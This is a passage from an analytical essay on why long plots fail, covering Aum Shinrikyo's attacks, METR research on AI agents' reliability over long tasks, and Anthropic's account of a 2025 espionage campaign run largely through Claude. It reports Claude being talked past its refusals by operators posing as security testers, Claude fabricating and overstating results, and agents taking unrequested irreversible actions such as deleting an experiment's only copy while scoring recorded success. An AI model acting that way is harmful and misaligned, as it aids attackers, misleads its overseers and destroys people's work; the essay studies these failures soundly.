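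## Aum Shinrikyo's attacks

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo also kept its crimes secret for years while making careless mistakes. Unlike Madoff, who only needed his clients to stay calm, Aum's leaders wanted to bring on the end of the world. They tried for five years to kill very large numbers of people, but their chemical attacks killed about two dozen.

Much of what outsiders know about the failures comes from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, which interviewed members of the sect, several of them on death row. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) describe the limits of this evidence in *オウム真理教*, the Japanese edition of their study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Prison visits lasted an hour at most, and the team could not record them. The head of the biological weapons program would not talk, so the story of his failures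 comes mainly from his colleagues. In the second edition, the team also withdrew its earlier finding that Aum's factory had produced a small amount of the nerve agent sarin.

### Members, money and scientists

Aum's founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a nearly blind acupuncturist who opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984 and later took the name Shoko Asahara. He had about 1,300 followers in July 1987 and about 4,000 at the end of 1989. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts the number in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1995 staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts membership at 40,000 to 60,000 worldwide and assets at more than $1 billion.

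Followers who became monks and nuns gave Aum everything they owned, and converts paid thousands of dollars for some initiation rites. The Diplomat's *Cult Shadow Still Looms Over Japan* (2011) reports that most of the money came from a computer business, and that Aum recruited at elite universities and placed members in government ministries.

Several of the recruits were scientists. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics and worked in a steel company's research department. Seiichi Endo had researched viruses at Kyoto University, and Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Tomomasa Nakagawa, who became Asahara's personal doctor, was one of Danzig's main informants. Bleek estimates that about a dozen people in the inner circle personally carried out the group's crimes.

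The first of these crimes covered up the accidental death of a follower during a religious exercise in 1988, while Aum was seeking legal status as a religious body. Asahara had the body burned in secret, then had the dead man's friend strangled for trying to leave the group. In November 1989 six members set out to kill Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families of followers. They planned to ambush him on his way home from work and make his death look natural, but they had chosen a public holiday, so they broke into his home at night instead and killed him, his wife and their one-year-old son.

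Nakagawa lost his Aum badge in the struggle and left it at the murder scene. This error could have ended the plan, but the police took 16 days to question the group, and by then Asahara was in Germany. The police did not solve the murders until after the subway attack.

### Failures that cost nothing

Asahara tried lawful politics before mass murder. Aum ran 25 candidates in the February 1990 general election and spent about $7 million. None won, and Asahara got 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. He decided that ordinary people were not worth saving.

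That spring, members drove three trucks around the Tokyo area, spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin, a powerful nerve poison. Their targets included two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Meanwhile, Asahara gathered about 1,000 followers on a distant island to escape the expected disaster. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside Aum realized that anything had happened. Nakagawa later said that the sprayings could be counted as 20 to 40 attacks, as one series, or as no attack at all, since the liquid was harmless.

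In 1993 Aum tried again with anthrax, first from the roof of its own building in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbors complained about the smell. The police took samples, but Bleek reports that nobody tested them until after the subway attack. That September, Australian customs officers found chemicals in the luggage of a party led by Asahara, some in bottles labeled as hand soap. A court fined Endo and Nakagawa 2,400 Australian dollars each. The group bought replacements locally and continued its trip.

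Aum had also turned to chemical weapons. The table combines Nakagawa's list of 12 chemical attacks with the earlier biological ones.

| When | Target | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Naval bases, an airport, parliament and other sites | 0 |
| 1993 | Parts of Tokyo, individuals and a subway station | 0 |
| November and December 1993 | The leader of a rival religious movement, twice | 0 |
| May 1994 | A lawyer who helped people leave Aum | 0 |
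| June 1994 | A residential area in Matsumoto | 8 |
| September 1994 to January 1995 | Individuals, in six attempts | 1 |
| March 1995 | The Tokyo subway | 14 |
| Spring 1995, after the subway attack | An underground shopping area | 0 |

On the night of June 27, 1994, Aum members released sarin from a truck in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. They were targeting three judges who lived nearby and were about to rule on a land dispute that Aum expected to lose. The judges survived, but the gas killed seven people and injured more than 500, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *AUM SHINRIKYŌ TIMELINE*, and an eighth victim died in 2008. The police at first suspected a local man, Yoshiyuki Kono, who had called for help when his wife collapsed. Aum remained free to attack again for almost nine months.

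Japanese courts convicted group members of the December 1994 murder of Tadahito Hamaguchi, whom Asahara suspected of being a spy. Bleek is therefore not quite right to describe the group's attempts to assassinate individuals with other chemicals as consistently unsuccessful.

The police finally moved against Aum after members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, whose sister belonged to the group, in February 1995 to get money out of him. He died soon afterwards. With the police preparing to raid its compounds, the leadership tried to disrupt the investigation by attacking the subway. On the morning of March 20, five members released sarin on trains on three lines. Danzig and colleagues report 13 deaths and about 6,000 people treated in hospital, many of whom had only mild symptoms. A fourteenth victim died in 2020. The police raided Aum two days after the attack and arrested Asahara in May. Japan executed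 him and 12 of his followers in 2018.

In the repeated-tries formula, the chance that a failure would end Aum's campaign was close to zero for most of these five years. Its failed attacks usually revealed nothing to its enemies, so it could try again as if for the first time.

### Why the police held back

CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes the study's description of the police effort as "remarkably lax". Part of the reason was Aum's legal recognition as a religious body, which brought tax benefits and protection against state interference. Tokyo's government at first refused to recognize Aum because parents had complained that it was taking in their underage children. The city gave way in August 1989, after followers confronted officials, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor.

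The Japanese police also had trouble imagining the crime and hardly suspected Aum of it, whereas the SEC's examiners had suspected Madoff, but of the wrong crime. Facts and Details' *TRIALS OF AUM SHINROKYO CULT MEMBERS AND FATE OF THE CULT* reports that Tatsuo Kainaka, who had led the prosecutors' investigations, later told the *Yomiuri Shimbun* that nobody thought a religious organization would try to destroy the government, and that no law made producing sarin a crime. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that officials' unwillingness to investigate had helped convince Aum that it was invincible.

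### Inside the organization

To help keep its weapons work secret, Aum left nearly all the important parts to a small group at the top, which kept it from using most of the talent it had recruited. Endo, who ran the biological program, had been trained to work with viruses, not bacteria. When his attacks failed, he blamed the equipment and others blamed the bacteria, and they could not easily ask an outsider who was right.

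Even the insiders did not fully trust one another. Nakagawa once asked Endo an innocent question about his laboratory and got a defensive answer. Each came to suspect that the other had secret orders from Asahara. Members saw signs that the program was failing. One fell into a tank of the supposed toxin, nearly drowned and showed no symptoms. Nakagawa tested the product on mice and found no effect, but he was not certain because some of the mice died anyway. A competent outsider could probably have quickly determined whether the product worked.

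Rank also distorted the work. Endo owed his high position largely to his religious standing and his fundraising. He had devised a rite in which converts paid to drink Asahara's blood, and his program survived repeated failures. Tsuchiya, who knew the most chemistry, had little power. In April 1994 he complained to Murai that the group was using an inferior method, and Murai scolded him severely. According to Tsuchiya, the two men who had chosen the method understood nothing about chemistry. His account flatters him, but Danzig and colleagues also concluded that Aum gave power to people badly placed to make technical decisions. CNAS adds that leaders exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara.

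Aum's members checked one another for disloyalty rather than for the errors that several people checking one another's work should catch. Toshihiro Ouchi testified at his trial that Asahara always assigned several people to a crime so that they would watch one another. Each assumed that somebody else would object if they were doing something wrong. When Nakagawa became depressed after the Sakamoto murders, Asahara shut him in a tiny cell for a month with videos of sermons playing around the clock. Nakagawa told the interviewers that this had built up his trust in Asahara.

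Asahara also set impossible deadlines. He ordered a factory that would make two tons of sarin a day, and about 100 members worked on building and running it. They built it in a hurry, and it leaked. In July 1994 a serious accident released toxic liquid inside and outside the building. The group tried and failed to recruit an experienced Russian engineer to fix the plant, and shut it down in December. Accidents were common in both weapons programs, but Danzig and colleagues found that the accidents did not deter the group.

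### What limited the death toll

Many of these errors, such as the years spent on biological weapons and the breakdowns at the factory, delayed Aum but did not stop it from trying again. In autumn 1990, police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but Aum took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not resume serious work on biological weapons until 1992.

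Errors that delay an attack can still save lives if someone eventually stops the plot. Nakagawa believed that Aum would have reached mass production within a few more years. His guess may be too confident, since the factory had never worked, but Aum had already made considerable amounts of sarin in the laboratory. If he was right, it took both Aum's errors and the police to prevent mass production. The errors may have kept Aum from having a working factory before the raid, and the raid left it no time to fix them.

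Other errors directly reduced the toll of the subway attack. Danzig and colleagues conclude that it would have killed more people if Aum had not destroyed its purer sarin some months earlier for fear of discovery, or if it had spread the poorer substitute more effectively. They do not estimate how many more. Destroying the purer sarin was a sensible precaution, because around that time newspapers were reporting traces of sarin near Aum's main compound and linking it to Matsumoto. The later attack was crude because Aum carried it out in haste.

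The formula for long plans treats every run as either a success or a failure, which does not describe this case well. Aum carried out its attack on March 20 and caused panic in the capital, but its earlier errors had reduced the number of people it could kill. It also failed in its immediate aim, since the raids went ahead. An unreliable actor may therefore still carry out a plan, but in a much weaker form than it intended.

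### Persistence or incompetence

Danzig and colleagues see Aum's history as a warning about persistence. They describe bizarre projects, wasted resources and countless mistakes, but stress that Aum kept trying, usually with a better design or a different weapon. They compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which the empty chambers create a false sense of safety. The chemical program supports this view. The first two sarin attacks killed nobody, but the Matsumoto attack, about six months after the second, was deadly. Tsuchiya had already shown that he could make sarin on a small scale, so each new attempt had a real chance of succeeding.

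The biological program supports the opposite view, that a lack of competence kept a determined group from causing a catastrophe. Bleek argues that the program would have failed even without some of its problems. Aum probably never obtained a dangerous organism, and if it had, it would probably have failed to produce enough, poisoned its own members or failed to spread what it made. Suppose it had a one-in-five chance of getting past each of these four obstacles. A single try would then have a 1-in-625 chance of success, and 20 independent tries would have only about a 3% chance of producing at least one success. Tries that depend on the same unqualified person are not independent, so the chance would be lower.

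*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) notes that the program failed despite impressive resources and dedicated staff. Aum also wanted nuclear weapons and bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium. *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (Daly, Parachini and Rosenau) found that large resources did not guarantee success in acquiring nuclear material, and that swindlers had cheated even sophisticated terrorists seeking it.

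The two readings agree more than they seem to. Repetition helped Aum with a task that one of its members could already do, but did almost nothing where nobody had the necessary skill. Aum killed people at Matsumoto and in Tokyo, but it never had dangerous competence. The main dispute is over what it would have achieved with several more years, and Nakagawa's opinion is the most direct evidence. Bleek finds the case reassuring because it suggests that killing with biological weapons is harder than people often assume, but worrying because many of the failures came from Aum's own bungling, and a later group may be less inept.

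The case may also exaggerate how often persistence succeeds. Investigators learned about the attacks of 1990 and 1993 because Aum later killed people in ways nobody could overlook. If it had given up after the anthrax failures, its attempts might have remained unknown. Other groups may have tried, failed and stopped without anyone noticing.

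## AI agents and people on long tasks

Researchers can't rerun Aum's plot to see how often it would have failed, but they can give people and AI agents the same ordinary tasks and compare how fast each group's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. Most of this evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and most of it concerns software.

### How METR measures time horizons

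An AI model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. In March, METR (2026) reported about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks. A model tries each task six to eight times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers then look for agents that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes a human, and finds the task length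 at which that chance is 50%.

To get the human times, METR hired contractors who worked in these fields. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended universities ranked in the world's top 100. They generally received the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible and paid them extra for speed or success. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (for three people, the cube root of the product of their times), so one very slow person affects it less than an ordinary average. Where METR had no reliable human times, it used experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

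The contractors started each task without any background on it, so METR compares the contractors to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, and so would the best engineers at AI companies.

The human testers also failed often, by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, according to METR's 2025 chart. METR ignored the failed attempts when it calculated task lengths. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explained that testers often failed for reasons it considered irrelevant.

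Leaving out people's failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because a person who gives up after four hours would have needed longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR had misjudged the human times by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time, which measures the speed of progress, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

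Others have argued that the horizons are far too long or far too short. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the true horizon more than the easy ones raise it. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model still succeeds more often than METR's testers did. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. This measure is more relevant here because it compares agents with fallible people instead of a fixed standard. But it depends on the testers' failures, and METR thought it could learn little about the tasks from many of them.

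### The November 2026 update

When METR published its first horizons in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Within a year, the tasks were almost too easy for measuring the best models. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the set contained few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long those would take humans. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

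*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, used a new set of tasks, including some that METR estimates would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly 40 times the best horizon twenty months earlier.

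The models did worse on the open-ended tasks that METR added. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer but hard when success is vague or takes months to show.

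Earlier results were consistent with this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* noted that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. Those models are now old. METR later found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when a program tested it. Much of what Cortés had to get right, such as whom to trust, could not have been scored by a program.

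### Constant and falling hazard rates

A time horizon gives one point on the curve of an agent's success rate against task length. For long plans, we also need to know how quickly the rest of the curve falls. In 2025, Ord proposed a simple model in which each agent's *hazard rate*, the chance that it fails in the next moment of a task if it has not failed yet, stays constant through the task. Time is measured as the minutes a human would need. Under this model, the 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task, 25% on a two-hour task and 12.5% on a three-hour task.

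This is the compounding formula with no recovery, using minutes instead of steps. It would hold if a task were a series of parts and failing any one of them meant failing the task. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

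The half-life model did not fit people. METR's testers had a half-life of an hour and a half, so they should have completed only about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long. They completed more than 20%. Ord thought people might be better than AI agents at repairing earlier mistakes.

Hamilton (2026) tested the idea of a constant rate in January. His starting point was a puzzle in biology. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but does not get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways of correcting errors. Hamilton wanted to know whether larger AI models had become more robust in a similar way, so he fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard rate change as the task goes on. It can be written

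S = 2^−(t/h)^k

where S is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever the value of k, which statisticians call the shape parameter. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so an actor that has survived the start of a task becomes less likely to fail in each later minute.

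Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and for people. It was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models of the time. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

On a task ten times as long as their 50% horizon, people would have about a 20% chance of success (10^0.37 ≈ 2.3, and 2^−2.3 ≈ 20%). An agent with k = 0.6 would have about a 6% chance on a task ten times its own horizon (10^0.6 ≈ 4, and 2^−4 ≈ 6%). With a constant hazard rate, the chance would be 2^−10, or about 0.1%.

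| Actor | k | Task a tenth as long as the 50% horizon | Task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.37 | 74% | 20% |
| Agent, low end of the range | 0.6 | 84% | 6% |
| Agent, high end of the range | 0.9 | 92% | 0.4% |
| Constant hazard rate | 1 | 93% | 0.1% |

A lower k makes an actor better at very long tasks and worse at short ones. People have a lower k than agents, so when an agent and a person have the same 50% horizon, the agent is more reliable on short tasks and the person on long ones.

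In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted Hamilton's result within two weeks. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He still concluded that there was an important gap between how people's and agents' success rates drop off on longer tasks.

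The difference between a constant and a falling rate matters a great deal to a plotter who can try again. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, 20 independent tries have a 2% chance of at least one success. If each try has a 6% chance, that rises to about 73%.

The gap between agents and people in the table would also shrink if agents' horizons kept growing. An agent with k = 0.6 would match a person's 20% chance on the long task if its 50% horizon were 2.4 times the person's. At the pace METR reported in November, agents' horizons grow that much in under five months. On a task a hundred times as long as the person's horizon, the agent would need a horizon about six times the person's to match the person, which would take about nine months.

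### Doubts about the comparison

Hamilton warned against relying on these numbers. METR had few long tasks, and he estimated two related quantities for each model from limited data. METR's logistic curve also fitted about as well as his. His curve did better for seven models and METR's for another seven, and one overall comparison slightly favored METR's.

The two curves nearly match in the middle and differ at the ends. If they are equally steep at the 50% point, METR's type of curve gives the agent with k = 0.6 about a 13% chance on the task ten times its horizon and gives people about 23%, so the human advantage shrinks from a factor of three to less than two. For short tasks, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's. He slightly preferred Hamilton's because it seemed more plausible in advance, but he called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

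Hamilton's curve cannot be right for people on very short tasks. With k = 0.37 and a horizon of an hour and a half, the longest task a person completes 99% of the time would take about a twentieth of a second. People reliably do things that take longer. One explanation is that some testers failed short tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty, as METR believed. Such early failures would make the human hazard rate appear to fall steeply even if nobody corrected any errors.

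Differences in skill could produce the same pattern, as Ord pointed out in 2025. Suppose half the testers have a half-life of 30 minutes, the rest have a half-life of ten hours, and nobody's hazard rate changes during a task. Together they would complete about 51% of 1.5-hour tasks and 22% of 12-hour tasks, which is close to what METR's testers did. Nearly all the successes on long tasks would come from the stronger half. Exceptional people with low, constant hazard rates would then explain the human record better than a general human ability to recover from mistakes.

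Agents also do better on some tasks than on others of the same length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had failed at random half the time, all six attempts at a task would have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. Most of its failures therefore came from being unable to do the task rather than from chance slips.

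This weakens both Ord's first model and the comforting reading of Hamilton's. An agent's hazard rate may seem to fall because the tasks it survives are the ones it was always going to complete. Repeated tries also help less than the 73% above implies, because that figure assumes they are independent. An agent that cannot do a necessary step will fail on all 20 tries, just as Aum's biological program kept failing. But an agent that keeps to tasks it can do may be far more reliable than its horizon implies.

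How long a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of the tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Such a flat stretch could also distort any estimate of k.

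### After the first mistake

METR's scores record only whether an attempt succeeded, so they cannot show whether agents that completed a long task did so by fixing their mistakes. Rahman and colleagues examined the individual steps agents took. Their annotators counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from every path to a solution. They counted a recovery whenever the agent still completed the task.

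Agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs that contained such a mistake and never noticed it in 38.5%. When they did notice, it was usually after an error message, and they caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a person who checked only that step would have seen nothing wrong.

A wrong step also made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. In the first third of a run, 58% of the mistakes were new, and the rest followed from earlier errors. In the last third, 39% were new.

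This is compatible with Hamilton's finding that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. The hazard rate covers only attempts that have not yet failed, whereas Rahman and colleagues counted errors in all runs, including those that could no longer succeed. A few runs that go wrong early and stay wrong can account for most of the late errors, while the others finish cleanly.

Coding agents recovered from mistakes far more often than computer-use agents, whose tasks consisted of typing commands into a text terminal. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A coding agent can see from a passing test that its repair worked, while a computer-use agent may notice its mistake and still get stuck.

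That explanation is plausible, but the two sets of tasks came from different benchmarks, and one may have been harder. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern of failure with all four programs they studied that connect a model to its tools, and concluded that the task and its feedback mattered more than the program.

The nurses who noticed none of their own medication errors show that people also rely on feedback. In laboratory studies, people caught more than 85% of some kinds of error, compared with the agents' 30.5% recovery rate, but those studies counted every small slip, and noticing an error is easier than saving the whole task. A fair comparison would have people attempt the same terminal tasks while annotators marked their first mistakes by the same rules. Until then, the evidence that people recover better than agents comes mainly from METR's testers, and the shape of their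 curve is uncertain.

Rahman and colleagues found 65 cases in which an agent took an unsafe action that its task did not require. Three quarters of these actions were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The scoring program recorded a success. An agent carrying out a secret plan could easily alert the victim by destroying things to get past a minor obstacle.

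### Success rates inside OpenAI

A second kind of evidence comes from AI companies' records of how their own agents perform at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. Without help, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The average covers large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

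OpenAI published its first *Research acceleration* report in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's summary, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true, because an agent that needs an occasional correction can still do most of the work.

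The best models METR has tested complete about half of tasks that take a working week, while OpenAI's agents complete slightly less than half of delegated tasks that take two to four hours. METR's tasks are at least ten times as long.

### Naam's critique and the case against it

Naam argues against influential AI forecasts by comparing them with such internal figures at 80% success. He estimated METR-style horizons for the same models from their scores on ECI, an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Those estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's. The horizons forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, were 111 and 114 times the internal ones, respectively. He found that the gap was widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts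 implied.

A rough calculation from the 50% range partly supports him. If the agents follow Hamilton's curve with k between 0.6 and 1, a rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length means their horizon grew by a factor of two to three. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it should have grown by a factor of about four between March and the autumn.

The strongest objection is that the two sets of figures measure different things, as METR had said well before Naam wrote. METR warns on its method page that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work, because METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs and need no knowledge of earlier conversations or of an existing codebase. On this view, Naam found the gap that METR had told readers to expect. That defends METR but not Naam's main target, the forecasters who treated its horizons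 as a measure of real work.

METR and OpenAI also measure task length differently. METR uses the time a newcomer needs, while a two-hour task at OpenAI presumably takes two hours for a researcher who knows the code. If a newcomer would need three times as long, a three-hour task at OpenAI would be a nine-hour task on METR's scale, and much of the gap at 50% success would disappear. This adjustment would not close a 33-fold gap.

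OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so those tasks are not a representative sample of their research. People delegate work that they expect an agent to manage, which makes its success rate higher than it would be on all their work. As agents improve, people delegate harder tasks, which makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose that in March half the delegated tasks were easy, and agents completed 40% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 22.5%. By November they complete 80% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, but only 30% of the tasks are easy. The overall rate is then 45%, whereas it would have been 55% if half the tasks were still easy.

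The first effect suggests that Naam rates the agents too highly, and the second suggests that he underestimates how fast they are improving. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger without knowing which tasks the researchers kept for themselves. An experiment could settle this by assigning tasks to agents at random, including tasks the researchers would never have delegated, and having people who knew the projects time themselves on similar tasks.

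The success rate on delegated tasks may still be the relevant one for a person who uses agents to do harm. That person would also delegate only the steps that agents do well, and could intervene when an agent got stuck.

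## The AI-run espionage campaign of 2025

In 2025, a group of hackers used Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, to do most of the work of trying to break into about thirty organizations. The hackers made the main decisions themselves. Claude often made mistakes, but the hackers still got into a handful of their targets before Anthropic closed their accounts.

### Who did what

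The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers. China's foreign ministry said the company had made accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

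People chose the targets and built the software that split the work into tasks and tracked progress. Claude looked for weaknesses in each target's systems, collected login details, sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value and wrote up the results. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the operators pretended to be testing the defenses of willing clients.

Claude had to wait for human approval before it attacked a system, used stolen login details on especially sensitive systems, or settled which data to take. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign, which seems to mean per target. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

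Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said the same work would have taken about ten people, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He also said the operation was not fully automatic and that people did the hardest part, which was building the software.

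### Invented successes

Nearly all the errors that Anthropic described were false or exaggerated claims of success. Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a secret discovery.

The human reviews kept many of these errors from spreading. Klein said Claude would list what it had found about a target and then wait until a person had looked at the list. CyberScoop counted at least four points where a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more. An invented result could therefore waste time in one stage without ruining the later ones.

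Some of the fabrications were also easy to catch, since a false password fails the first time anyone tries it. But a reviewer has to know the subject or search for it to recognize that a supposed secret is public. Anthropic wrote that the attackers had to validate every claimed result carefully, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Human review turned Claude's false claims of success into delays, but reviewers could check only what Claude reported. If it overlooked a weakness or marked a valuable file as worthless, they would probably never find out.

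The total time the attackers lost to the errors is hard to estimate. If all thirty targets had needed six reviews of 20 minutes each, the longest review time in Anthropic's examples, the reviews would have taken 60 hours, or about a week and a half of one person's work. Most targets probably never reached six reviews, but following up on false claims may have taken much longer than a routine approval.

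Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, suggested that errors might also be a reason for the attackers' low success rate (Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*). He may be right, but Anthropic did not explain why the other attempts failed. Some of the targets were presumably well defended, and nobody knows how many of them a skilled human team would have got into.

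### Thirty targets at once

If the "handful" was five, the campaign failed against 25 of its 30 targets. An employer would not tolerate an agent with that failure rate, but a spy agency can accept 25 failures and still benefit from the five successes.

Even a much lower success rate might have been enough. If each of thirty independent attempts had a 5% chance of breaching its target, the chance of at least one breach would be 79%. At 15% each, at least one breach would be almost certain, and the chance of three or more would be 85%.

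Attacking many targets at once is also safer for the attacker than attacking one after another. In the earlier example of repeated tries, each try had a 5% chance of success and each failure had a 10% chance of ending the campaign, so the chance of at least one success was about 34%. If all thirty attacks are already under way, an alarm at one target may come too late to protect the others. If the defenders always react too late, the chance of at least one success goes back up to 79%.

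Few human teams could work on thirty intrusions at the same time. Claude kept separate records for each target and could resume work days later. At the busiest times it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Its work was fast and cheap enough to make up for a good deal of unreliability.

This approach works only for an attacker who is content to breach any of the targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, adapting one successful method to each. The criminal mainly wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but tried more than a dozen ways to get it and failed each time.

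The attempts were not fully independent either, since they all relied on Claude, so the 79% is probably too high.

### How Anthropic caught the group

Anthropic attributed the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack", and on its account the volume of activity exposed the group. It did not mention Claude's errors as a cause, or any target that had raised the alarm, though a false password might have alerted a target's security staff.

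Errors may still have contributed indirectly to the campaign's exposure. A group that expects most of its attempts to fail has to make more of them, which raises the chance that one succeeds but also the chance that someone notices. If each target carries an independent 5% chance of exposing the whole campaign, thirty targets bring the chance of exposure to 79%.

The group made this worse by running all the attempts through one American company that could see what its customers were doing. Even if the thirty break-ins succeeded or failed separately, that company could discover them all. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to use a private model. She concluded that the hackers wanted to be seen, perhaps to send a message to Washington.

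That is speculation, and one detail in Anthropic's account counts against it. The group seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, which would make little sense if publicity was the main aim. The hackers may have just thought Claude was the best tool available. Because of the handover, closing the accounts may not have ended all the spying, and Anthropic could not see whether the group went on to use other companies' models.

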